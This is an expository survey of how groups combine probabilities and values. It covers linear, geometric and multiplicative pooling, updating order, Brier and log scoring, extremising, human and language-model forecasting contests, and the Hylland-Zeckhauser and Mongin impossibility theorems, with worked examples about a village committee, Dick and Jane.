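Lehrer and Wagner respond to their own theorem by giving up the independence condition. In their main example, someone gives horses A, B and C chances of 4/9, 2/9 and 1/9 of winning a race, with 2/9 left for the rest of the field. "A or B wins" then has a probability of 2/3, and "B or C wins" has a probability of 1/3. Both are true only if B wins, which has a probability of 2/9, the product of the two. The events are therefore independent, but only because of these particular numbers, and no bettor would care whether a pooled forecast preserved that independence.

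The example gives a good reason not to require a group to preserve every independence, but little reason to ignore Nora and Felix's agreement about the boiler, which comes from knowing how boilers and weather work. Lehrer and Wagner concede in a note that independence can matter, as it does for repeated trials, and that averaging may then produce puzzling results. Dietrich and List think groups should preserve only the independence that reflects the causal connections between events.

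Even that may be too strict when the group is unsure whom to trust. Suppose Nora thinks a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time and Felix thinks 20 percent. Both treat successive tosses as independent. An observer who thinks exactly one of them is right, and that each is equally likely to be, should assign two heads in a row a probability of 0.34. If the first toss lands heads, she should become 80 percent confident that Nora is right, which raises her credence in a second head to 0.68. A linear pool with equal weights gives the same figures. The correlation between tosses is reasonable here because the first toss is evidence about the coin.

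The same reasoning works for the fair only if whoever is right about the weather is also right about the boiler. If Nora has serviced the boiler for years and Felix is a keen amateur forecaster, a wet day is no evidence about which of them understands boilers, so the committee has no good reason to move from 0.25 to 0.34. A linear pool treats each member's opinions as a package to accept or reject, which is often a bad description of what people know.

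Elkin and Pettigrew take a harder line on independence. They cite an argument by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli that a group that fails to preserve it will accept a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, the committee could use its linear pool for most prices but still treat rain and the boiler as independent, and make these bets:

- It pays 34p for a bet that returns £1 if both events happen.
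- It sells for 25p a bet that pays out 50p if it rains.
- It sells for 50p a bet that pays out £1 if the boiler breaks down, with a refund if it doesn't rain.

The committee loses 9p in every case, but it can avoid the loss by charging 68p for the last bet, the price its pooled probabilities imply. The linear pool is a coherent probability function, so nobody can guarantee a profit from a group that uses it consistently. The bets show that the group shouldn't combine the pool with a belief in independence that the pool contradicts, but they don't show which of the two it should give up.

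Lehrer and Wagner keep the condition that a group pools each state separately, but Wagner (2014) calls it stringent in a later lecture, *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*. He describes what happens if people may use only whole percentages. With three or more states, the only rules left either copy one member or ignore everybody. Averaging fails because the rounded results may not add up to 100. If one person's credences are 50, 25 and 25 percent and another's are 51, 24 and 25, the averages are 50.5, 24.5 and 25, and rounding the halves up gives a total of 101.

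Another option is to preserve independence only for the opinions the members actually hold, rather than for every possible set of opinions. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, describes ways to do this for the instances of independence that matter to the members. Nora and Felix could average their credences in rain, average their credences in a breakdown, and multiply the results, which gives 0.25 as the probability that both happen. The drawback is that the committee must decide which instances matter before it pools.

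### Learning before or after pooling

Updating causes a similar problem. Suppose for the winter fair Nora gives rain, snow and dry weather credences of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while Felix gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. They then learn from a reliable forecast that it won't be dry. If the committee averaged their credences before the forecast, it gave rain 0.35 and snow 0.15, so its credence in rain is now 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.70. If Nora and Felix update first, their credences in rain become 0.75 and 0.5, which average 0.625. Geometric pooling gives about 0.634 in either order, because it satisfies external Bayesianity.

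The two linear answers differ because updating the pool changes the members' influence on it. Elkin and Pettigrew give a formula from Raiffa in which each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the credence they had in the evidence. Nora gave "not dry" 0.8 and Felix gave it 0.2, so their equal weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the updated pool's probability of rain is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that a linear pool with fixed weights satisfies external Bayesianity only if it is dictatorial. In a particular case, the order of pooling and updating still makes no difference if the members gave the evidence the same probability, or if they agree about rain after updating on it.

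This is also why external Bayesianity conflicts with pooling each event on its own. The argument for linear pooling showed that, with three or more states, a function f that pools events one at a time must preserve sums. But someone who learns that it will rain or snow updates by dividing their credence in rain by their credence in "rain or snow", so f must also preserve ratios if the order of pooling and updating is not to matter. An arithmetic average preserves sums but not ratios, a geometric average does the reverse, and copying one member's credences preserves both. This last rule, dictatorship, meets ten of the conditions in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a survey that takes this as a warning that a rule can satisfy many conditions without being useful.

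There is disagreement about whether the order should matter. Dietrich and List worry about manipulation. Suppose the committee will hire a marquee only if its credence in rain is above two thirds. A chair who wants the marquee could keep the forecast to herself until the others have pooled, making the committee's credence 0.70 instead of 0.625. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a similar difficulty in court. If a company's board is liable when its credence in some harm exceeds a threshold, the verdict shouldn't depend on which calculation the court uses.

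But Elkin and Pettigrew also give a case where fixed weights seem wrong. Daniel and Fang are equally expert about horses. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very likely won yesterday, while Fang thinks it very unlikely. A newspaper then reports that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better record, so it seems natural to give him more weight in a forecast of today's race.

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, makes a sharper version of this argument. Alice assigns probability 0.9 to there being no disease outbreak, 0.1 to a mild one and 0 to a severe one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When both learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who sees only these final opinions, and thinks the two equally credible, has no reason to favour either. Someone who also knows the earlier opinions has reason to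 trust Bob, because Alice thought an outbreak unlikely. Updating the linear pool gives a mild outbreak a probability of only about 0.09. Geometric pooling is undefined here, because either Alice or Bob initially assigns zero to each possibility.

According to Yang, pooling after the update throws away information about who predicted the evidence. The committee can keep that information by writing down everyone's credences before the forecast. If it then adjusts the weights by Raiffa's formula, it gets 0.70 whether it pools before or after updating, so the chair gains nothing by waiting. But the adjustment still applies one weight to all of a person's opinions. Felix may be bad at predicting dry days but good at telling rain from snow, and Nora's success with the forecast would then be a weak reason to prefer her other opinions to his.

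Yang would require pooling and updating to give the same result in either order only when the experts agree on the probability of every state that the evidence rules out. In that case they also agree on the probability of the evidence, so learning it doesn't affect their relative credibility. Yang also assumes that the decision maker respects unanimous advice about acts, values an act more highly if every expert comes to do so, and, when choosing between two acts, ignores states in which they have the same outcome. Together with the order condition, these assumptions lead to linear pooling. If the order must never matter, the assumptions about unanimous advice and rising valuations are enough to make one expert a dictator, at least when there are four or more states.

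Yang's result depends heavily on the assumption about rising valuations. For a bet that pays out if it rains, the assumption implies that if no expert's credence in rain changes, the group's probability of rain can't change either, whatever happens to the experts' other opinions. So the assumption includes event-by-event pooling, which geometric pooling violates. The result gives people who already accept that condition a reason to stop requiring external Bayesianity, but it gives defenders of geometric pooling little reason to change their minds.

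### Uncertain evidence and private evidence

Most forecasts don't rule anything out, so they are uncertain evidence. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, shows that externally Bayesian rules give the same result whether people update on such evidence before or after pooling, if the group describes the evidence by how much it changes people's odds. Describing it by the credence people end up with doesn't work. Suppose Nora and Felix both respond to a vague forecast by setting their credence in rain to 0.7 and keeping the ratio of snow to dry weather as it was. If they do this before geometric pooling, the group's credence in rain is about 0.72. If the group pools first and then makes the same change, its credence is exactly 0.70.

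News may also reach only some members. In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich distinguishes public information, which everybody learns, from private information, which one person learns, and from information that reaches some members but not all. He also separates information about events to which the group assigns credences from information about other events. A committee with credences only about the weather has no credence in "the radio will forecast rain", so it can't update on the broadcast in the ordinary way, although a generalised form of Bayes' rule still applies. For each of the six resulting types of information, Dietrich works out which pooling rules make the group update correctly. In every case, only weighted geometric rules do. He doesn't require the weights to add up to one, so these rules include multiplicative pooling.

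The types differ in what they require of the weights. Suppose a broadcast doubles the odds on rain for anyone who hears it. Each listener with weight w multiplies the group's odds by 2^w, so the group's odds double only if the listeners' weights add up to one. If everybody hears every broadcast, all the weights must add up to one, as in ordinary geometric pooling. If each broadcast reaches a single person, each weight must be one, as in simple multiplicative pooling. In a committee of three where every broadcast reached exactly two people, each weight would have to be a half.

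Any positive weights work when the facts only rule out some of the group's states, as in the example where Nora and Felix each learned something about the roll of a die.

No fixed weights can correctly handle both broadcasts that everyone hears and broadcasts that only one person hears. The credences alone don't show which kind of broadcast produced them. To handle both correctly, the committee would have to ask its members what they had heard as well as what they now believe.

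## Which pooling rules make the most accurate forecasts?

We can also choose between pooling rules by comparing the accuracy of their forecasts. Each year, the village committee could record its members' credences that it will rain on the day of the fair, apply each rule to them, and see which rule's forecasts were closest to what happened. Researchers have made such comparisons for political and economic events.

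### Scoring a forecast

The *Brier score* is the penalty from the accuracy argument for linear pooling, the squared distance between a forecast and the truth (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives an example in which the true chance of an event is 60 percent. The expected scores for two possible forecasts are:

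- **Stating 0.60:** 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- **Stating 0.75:** 0.6 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0.75² = 0.2625

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters always expect their best score from stating their real credence, as they do here. Tournament organisers can lose this property by accident. Suppose a platform averages each person's daily scores and stops when the event happens. If the event has a 60 percent chance of happening in the first half of the period and no chance afterwards, stating 75 percent in the first half gives an expected score of 0.15, which is better than the 0.168 from stating the honest 60 percent, because lower scores are better. The exaggeration helps because, when the event doesn't happen, the easy forecasts of zero in the second half lower the forecaster's average error.

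The *logarithmic score* is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If someone gives 0.99 to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. At 0.999, the Brier score barely changes, but the logarithmic score rises to 6.9.

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events happen as often as they predict. For example, it rains on 70 percent of the days they give a 0.7 chance of rain. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, since someone who says 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated in a place where it rains on half of all days. Good forecasts are also *sharp*, meaning close to 0 or 1.

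### Why averages do well but are too cautious

Nora gave rain a credence of 0.9 and Felix gave it 0.6. If it rains, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.085, while the linear pool of 0.75 scores 0.0625. If it stays dry, their scores average 0.585 and the pool scores 0.5625. The pool does better by 0.0225 either way. For any linear pool P and result y,

Σᵢ wᵢ(pᵢ − y)² = (P − y)² + Σᵢ wᵢ(pᵢ − P)²

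The last term measures how far the members are from the pool. It can't be negative, so the pool's score is always at least as good as the weighted average of its members' scores. By Jensen's inequality, the same is true for any penalty that is a convex function of the forecast, meaning that its graph never bends downward, such as the logarithmic score. It is also true of geometric pooling under the logarithmic score, because the logarithm of the weighted product is the weighted average of the members' logarithms, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 can only raise it.

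The guarantee concerns the average member, not the best one. When it rained, Nora beat the pool easily.

A pooled forecast can be miscalibrated even when every forecaster is calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and Nora and Felix each consult a different instrument that is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. Each forecasts a 0.8 or 0.2 probability of rain, and each is calibrated. When both forecast 0.8, the odds of rain are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so it rains on 94 percent of those days and a pooled forecast of 0.8 is too low.

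| Forecast | When both say 0.8 | When they disagree | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either member alone | 0.8 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.160 |
| Linear or geometric pool | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.131 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.94 | 0.5 | **0.118** |

Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that this happens to every linear pool of calibrated forecasters who sometimes disagree, provided more than one has a positive weight. The equation above helps explain why. If a forecaster is calibrated, the average of p × y over many days equals the average of p². The average of P × y for the pool is therefore the weighted average of the members' p². If the pool were calibrated, this would equal the average of P², but the average of P² is smaller by exactly the members' spread around the pool. So outcomes vary more strongly with the pool's forecasts than they should, meaning the forecasts are too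 cautious.

Linear pools of forecasts about amounts have a similar fault. Suppose Nora's forecast of rainfall is a bell curve centred on 10 millimetres, and Felix's is an equally wide curve centred on 20. A linear pool covers both ranges and may have two humps. Averaging the two medians, the two 90th percentiles and so on gives a single bell curve centred on 15. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that such *quantile averages* are sharper than the linear pool and keep the shape the forecasts share. But if one forecaster is mistaken, the wider linear pool may be the better forecast.

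### Pushing the pool away from 0.5

To *extremise* a probability is to move it away from 0.5, towards 0 or 1. A common method raises the odds to a power *a* greater than one. With *a* = 2, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, the correction Nora and Felix needed.

If *n* people pool geometrically with equal weights, raising the group's odds to the power *n* gives the multiplicative pool. A smaller power is appropriate when the members share some of their evidence. In the committee of three where each broadcast reached exactly two people, giving each member a weight of one half is the same as pooling geometrically with equal weights and then raising the odds to the power *a* = 1.5.

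Ranjan and Gneiting's correction passes the linear pool through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), the correction raises probabilities above 0.5 and lowers those below it if the curve's two parameters are equal and greater than one. With both set to 3, for example, 0.8 becomes 0.94 and 0.5 does not change. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method to forecasts of amounts.

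Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons for extremising in a 2014 paper. The first is random error near the ends of the scale. Suppose the evidence justifies a credence of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, but one person's odds are 4.75 times too low and another's are 4.75 times too high. They report 0.80 and 0.99, which average about 0.89. The average is too low because a probability has little room to rise above 0.95 and much more room to fall below it. A geometric pool avoids this problem because the two errors cancel when the odds are multiplied. The median of a large group also avoids it.

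The other reason is that a group may know more than any of its members, as the panel of climate experts with separate evidence does. Sensible people keep their probabilities closer to 0.5 when they know they are missing information, so the average of their views is more cautious than the group's combined evidence warrants.

Extremising can also make forecasts worse. If Nora and Felix both say 0.8 because they read the same instrument, raising the pool to 0.94 worsens the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18. The harm is greater when members are overconfident, and their pool may need to be moved back towards the middle, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls *anti-extremising*.

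Extremising can also make forecasts of rare events worse. Suppose a river floods in one year out of ten, and Nora and Felix find separate evidence that raises each of their credences from 0.1 to 0.3. If their evidence is independent, together it justifies a credence of about 0.62. Extremising their shared 0.3 with *a* = 2 gives 0.16, which is further from 0.62 than the unadjusted 0.3. This happens because extremising pushes credences away from 0.5 rather than away from their shared prior of 0.1.

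A theorem in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives limited support for extremising in general. It applies to a rule similar to geometric pooling when each forecaster sees part of the evidence. If some forecasters know more than others, moving the pooled forecast slightly away from 0.5 is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a large move, and even a small one makes the pooled forecast worse for some sets of forecasts.

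### Tests on people's forecasts

Much of the evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, launched in 2010. Teams competed to find the best ways to collect and combine forecasts of geopolitical events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026).

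In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues reported that a geometric pool with an extremising power was more accurate than several widely used rules. They tested it on some of the tournament's data, from more than 1,300 people forecasting 69 events.

The project also identified *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally good records. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has claimed that the median of the superforecasters' forecasts was 35 to 72 percent more accurate than any other research team's. The company sells forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the claim. The figure also combines the effects of taking a median and choosing good forecasters, so it is weak evidence that the median is a good pooling rule.

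*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared pooling rules on the same people, using thirty forecasts per question from human forecasting tournaments. The median generally had a better Brier score than the mean, probably because a few wild forecasts affect it less. The study also tried keeping only the ten or twenty forecasts that ranked highest on various indicators, many based on the forecasters' written explanations. Fewer of these selections improved on the median of all thirty forecasts than improved on the mean.

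### Pools of language models

Language models make it easy to collect many forecasts of one event. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that forecasts each question several times. Using five forecasts instead of one greatly improved its Brier score, and using fifteen helped a little more. With ten forecasts, the mean scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138 and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts 0.1142. Runs of the same system probably differ mostly by chance, so a more complex formula could add little. Adding a "supervisor" agent that tried to resolve disagreements between forecasts helped substantially more.

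The rule mattered more in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which pooled different models. The arithmetic mean scored 0.313 and the median 0.343 (lower is better), while the geometric mean of odds did worse than both. All three did worse than always answering 0.5, which would have scored 0.25, and the arithmetic mean picked the right side only 51 percent of the time. Its lead over the other two is weak evidence for linear pooling, because the rule that stays closest to 0.5 has an advantage when forecasts are confident but nearly worthless. Extremising would have made the scores worse. A logistic regression that learned from earlier answers how to combine the models scored 0.241.

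Adding people to the pool doesn't always help either. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) measured how closely people's and models' predictions about new ventures correlated with the results. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74. Combining its predictions with the best human's lowered this to 0.67, while combining them with those of the second-best model, GPT-5 Mini, raised it to 0.77, a gain that was not statistically significant. Pools of all the humans, all twenty models, or everybody did worse than Gemini alone. The study combined predictions made separately, so people and models might still do better by working together.

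Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
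| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 in a separate comparison of team sizes. Much larger teams did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 that summer. A median is robust to a few bad forecasts but not to many, so choosing which forecasters to include can matter more than choosing the formula.

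Individual AI systems have improved too. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Metaculus bot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026) reports that an AI won the cup for the first time a year later, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that it took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post in the newsletter Telling the Future, likens such successes to exhibition results because the cup is not a strict head-to-head test. The post's author works with a rival forecasting company.

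The Forecasting Research Institute made a broader claim in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, based on its own benchmark. Good Judgment disputes this in *Not So Fast*, saying that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

### From accurate forecasts to decisions

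Most of these contests ask whether something will happen, but a group choosing between acts needs to know what would happen *if* it chose each one. Success at the first task may not carry over to the second. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

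A better score also may not change a decision. With Ruth's utilities, the field is better than the hall only if the chance of rain is below 0.4. Nora and Felix's pooled credence is 0.75, 0.79 or 0.93, depending on the rule, so the committee should choose the hall in every case. The Brier score is equivalent to averaging a forecast's losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. A committee whose threshold is always 0.4 could reasonably prefer a rule with a worse Brier score if that rule led to fewer serious mistakes near that threshold.

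Ways of pooling values can't be scored against outcomes as forecasts can. The committee can check the weather to see whether 0.75 or 0.93 was the better forecast, but no later event will show whether a cramped fair is worth 6 or 8. Asking villagers afterwards how much they enjoyed the hall would test the committee's predictions about their enjoyment, but it wouldn't show how much weight to give Ruth's wishes when they conflict with Felix's.

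## Why does separate pooling conflict with unanimous preferences?

In the duel and in Raiffa's panel, separate pooling rejected an act that everybody wanted. Even with more accurate forecasts, no pooling rule can prevent this in every case, except by copying one member.

### Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, asked whether a group could decide as a single rational person does, with one set of probabilities and one utility function. They put four conditions on the procedure:

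- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities. The village committee can't raise its credence in rain because the members who expect rain would suffer most from it.
- The group's utilities depend only on the members' utilities. Ruth's wishes can't count for less because she is a poor forecaster.
- If all the members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them. Otherwise the committee could ignore everyone and always use the same figures.
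- The result is Pareto optimal, so the group never chooses an act when everybody prefers another available act.

They proved that only dictatorial rules for pooling beliefs meet all four conditions. Linear and geometric pooling fail unless one person has all the weight, and multiplicative pooling fails too.

Later proofs show that the conflict remains without the first two conditions, which keep beliefs and values apart. For one fixed set of opinions, these proofs cover any probabilities and utilities the group might adopt, however it arrived at them. So a committee that let its members' hopes influence its probabilities would do no better at respecting unanimous preferences. The conflict comes from requiring the group to have a single set of probabilities and a single utility function.

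### Dick and Jane

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish gave such a proof in 1989 for two people, Dick and Jane. According to Levi's *Pareto unanimity and consensus* (2012), they held that a consensus should keep every comparison on which all the parties agree.

In this example, there are two possible states, rain and dry weather, and three possible prizes: nothing, a hamper and a weekend by the sea. Dick and Jane will share whatever they win. Both prefer the weekend to the hamper and the hamper to nothing. Each assigns utility 0 to winning nothing and utility 1 to the weekend.

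| | Credence in rain | Utility of the hamper |
|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Let P be the group's probability of rain and U its utility for the hamper, on the same scale. Dick and Jane would both rather win the weekend if it rains than enter a lottery with less than a 10 percent chance of winning it, so P must be at least 0.1. Both prefer a lottery with more than a 30 percent chance to the bet on rain, so P can't exceed 0.3. Their shared preferences between the hamper and different chances of the weekend likewise require U to be between 0.1 and 0.4. Any compromise therefore lies in a rectangle, with Dick's opinions at one corner and Jane's at the opposite corner.

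The midpoint, where P is 0.2 and U is 0.25, looks like a fair compromise. Now suppose Dick and Jane receive two more complicated offers, which give them nothing if they don't win the prize.

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Offer A | 80% chance of the hamper | 3.5% chance of the weekend |
| Offer B | 21.5% chance of the weekend | 20% chance of the hamper |

The expected utility of A minus that of B is

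0.8PU + 0.035(1 − P) − 0.215P − 0.2(1 − P)U = (P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) − 0.015

The product is (−0.1) × (−0.15) = 0.015 for Dick and 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 for Jane, so both are indifferent between the offers. If offer A also includes an added one-in-a-thousand chance of the weekend, whatever the weather, both people prefer it, so the group must prefer it too. This requires (P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) to be greater than 0.014.

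Both people would also prefer A with a smaller improvement, which would bring the required product closer to 0.015. The group must agree with them however small the improvement is, so the product must be at least 0.015. Inside the rectangle, P is at most 0.1 from 0.2 and U is at most 0.15 from 0.25, so the product reaches 0.015 only at two corners, which are Dick's opinions and Jane's opinions.

Every compromise fails. At the midpoint, for example, the improved offer A is worth 0.069 and offer B is worth 0.083, so the group chooses B even though Dick and Jane both prefer A. Dick values A mostly for the small chance of the weekend in dry weather, while Jane values it mostly for the likely hamper if it rains.

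The argument works for disagreements of any size. Suppose Dick's credence in rain is 0.200 and Jane's is 0.201, and their utilities for the hamper are 0.250 and 0.251. The rectangle is tiny, but suitable offers still rule out every point except the same two corners.

However, the harm may be tiny too. With only these three prizes, if the group uses the midpoint and overrides a shared preference, at least one of the two people loses at most half a millionth of the difference in value between nothing and the weekend. The theorem rules this out just as it rules out sending two men to a duel, however small the loss, so a group whose members nearly agree may have little practical reason to worry about it.

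### When differences in belief line up with differences in value

Ex ante aggregation averages Dick's and Jane's expected utilities, so it ranks one option above another whenever they both do. The table shows what each prize contributes in each state.

| | Dick | Jane | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamper if it rains | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.065 |
| Weekend if it rains | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Hamper if it stays dry | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.185 |
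| Weekend if it stays dry | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Whatever the weather, Dick values the hamper at a tenth of the weekend and Jane values it at four tenths. But in the averages, it is worth 0.325 of the weekend in the rain and about 0.23 in dry weather, even though neither person thinks that rain makes a hamper better. The average is higher in the rain because Jane, who values the hamper more, gives rain three times as much credence as Dick does, so her tastes count for more in that state.

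A group with a single probability and a single utility can't reproduce these averages. If it uses the midpoints of the members' credences and utilities, a hamper in the rain is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 instead of 0.065. The difference of 0.015 is the *covariance* between the two, which measures how far the members who expect rain more also like hampers more.

In a larger group, the covariance can be zero. Suppose two more people join, one with Dick's credence and Jane's utility, the other with Jane's credence and Dick's utility. The members still disagree about both rain and hampers, but their credences are no longer correlated with their utilities. The average value of a hamper in the rain is now (0.01 + 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.03) / 4 = 0.05, the same value that separate pooling gives. The other averages match too, so the committee of four can use the midpoint without overriding any unanimous preference.

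### Mongin's theorem

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that if the members of a group of any size obey Savage's axioms, and the group also obeys them and satisfies a weak Pareto condition, then the group's preferences must be the same as one member's. The theorem assumes that no member's probabilities are a weighted combination of other members' probabilities, and that no member's utilities are a weighted combination of other members' utilities plus a constant. It therefore doesn't apply to the committee of four, whose members have only two sets of probabilities and two sets of utilities among them. Mongin notes that without such restrictions, other group preferences may satisfy the conditions.

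The restriction on utilities is equivalent to requiring that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. Jane, for example, is indifferent between the hamper and a 40 percent chance of the weekend, while Dick prefers the chance. Suppose they will receive the hamper unless a certain event happens, in which case they will get the 40 percent chance instead. Dick doesn't mind whether the event is rain or a draw with a 10 percent probability, because he thinks these are equally likely. Jane doesn't mind either, because she is indifferent between the hamper and the chance. The group must therefore be indifferent as well, so either it gives rain a probability of 0.1 or it values the hamper at 0.4, as Jane does.

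Only Jane has a preference between the hamper and a 10 percent chance of the weekend, so by the same argument the group must adopt either her probability of rain, 0.3, or Dick's value for the hamper, 0.1. The group can meet both this requirement and the previous one only by adopting both of Dick's opinions or both of Jane's. The same reasoning applies to each person in a larger group. If the group gives any weight to a person's separate wishes, it must adopt that person's probabilities, so it can count several people's wishes only if they have the same beliefs.

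Savage's framework doesn't contain ready-made lotteries like these, so Mongin used Savage's axiom that events can be divided very finely to construct the comparisons he needed.

Even dictatorship fails under the strong Pareto condition, which requires the group to prefer one act to another whenever somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference. Suppose the group copies Jane, who is indifferent between the hamper and the 40 percent chance of the weekend. Dick prefers the chance, so the condition requires the group to prefer it too. A weaker condition, which only requires the group to be indifferent when every member is, would allow the group's preferences to be the exact reverse of one member's. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin shows that these results hold for any two people who have different probabilities, as long as neither's utility function is a rescaled or reversed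 version of the other's.

### Which of Savage's axioms conflict with the Pareto principle?

Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, trace the conflict to two of Savage's axioms, P3 and P4. They argue that either axiom alone is incompatible with strong Pareto. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* calls the axioms eventwise monotonicity and weak comparative probability. Dick and Jane's averages violate both axioms.

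Eventwise monotonicity means that replacing an outcome with a better one in some states can't make an act worse. If a fourth prize, a day trip, has a utility of 0.28 for both Dick and Jane, the group prefers it to the hamper, which has an average utility of 0.25. But if they will receive the prize only if it rains, the hamper is worth 0.065 and the day trip is worth 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.056, so the group prefers the hamper.

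Weak comparative probability means that the prize doesn't affect which of two events a group would rather bet on. If the prize is the weekend, a lottery with a 23 percent chance of winning is worth 0.23 to the committee and a bet on rain is worth 0.20, so the committee prefers the lottery. If the prize is the hamper, the lottery is worth 0.23 × 0.25 = 0.0575 and the bet on rain is worth 0.065, so the committee prefers to bet on rain. Anyone inferring the committee's credence in rain from its bets would therefore get a different answer for each prize.

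A group can avoid the conflict by giving up these axioms and letting the utility of an outcome depend on the state. It can still keep Savage's *sure-thing principle*, by which it ignores any state in which the two acts it is comparing have the same outcome. The averages in the table then count as acceptable preferences. Mongin calls this solution mathematically trivial, because a sum of the members' expected utilities automatically obeys the remaining axioms. He also doubts that it solves the real problem, because once utility depends on the state, preferences no longer determine probabilities, whether for a group or an individual. For example, the choices of Dick and Jane's group fit a probability of 0.2 for rain and a utility of 1 for the weekend in any weather. They also fit a probability of 0.5 for rain, with a utility of 0.4 for the weekend in the rain and 1.6 in dry weather, if the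 hamper's utilities are rescaled in the same way.

One way to recover the probabilities is to ask people what they would choose if they had some other specified credence in rain. Their answers can show how much they value each outcome in each state. Mongin proved that if the group must respect unanimity in these hypothetical choices as well as the real ones, the conflict returns in any set of states where people's values are diverse enough. This requires that, in each of those states, each person prefers one lottery to another when everyone else is indifferent between the two.

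This may not be true of every state. Mongin imagines two holidaymakers who want different activities in good weather but don't care which they do in bad weather. His theorem then doesn't apply in the bad-weather states. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish extended their result to utilities that depend on the state. They found that, provided those utilities can be identified, two people can still reach a compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

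State-dependent utility might therefore suit a committee that only has to choose where to hold a fair, but it is less useful to an expert panel that also has to report the chance of rain.

### How this differs from Arrow's theorem

Dictatorship also appears in the best-known theorem about group choice, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into a group ranking. With at least three options, only a dictatorial rule both respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options solely by how the members rank that pair.

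A common response is that rankings contain too little information. If we also know how strongly people want things, and can compare one person's gain with another's, we can add up their utilities, which avoids dictatorship and still respects unanimity.

The same information doesn't help Dick and Jane. Suppose we learn that going from nothing to the weekend is worth exactly as much to Dick as to Jane. We can then justify giving their utilities equal weight, so the group should value the hamper at 0.25. But the proof excluded every value strictly between 0.1 and 0.4, whatever the reason for choosing it. The proof also didn't use Arrow's condition about pairs or require a rule that works for other combinations of opinions. A group can use comparisons of utility to weigh Dick's interests against Jane's when they agree about the weather, but these comparisons don't remove the conflict caused by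 their different beliefs.

### Leaving some options unranked

Some theorists respond by weakening the Pareto principle. Others keep it but don't require the group to rank every pair of acts. At the extreme, a group could prefer one act to another exactly when all its members do. It would respect every unanimous preference, but it couldn't choose between the hamper and a 25 percent chance of the weekend, because Jane prefers the hamper and Dick prefers the chance.

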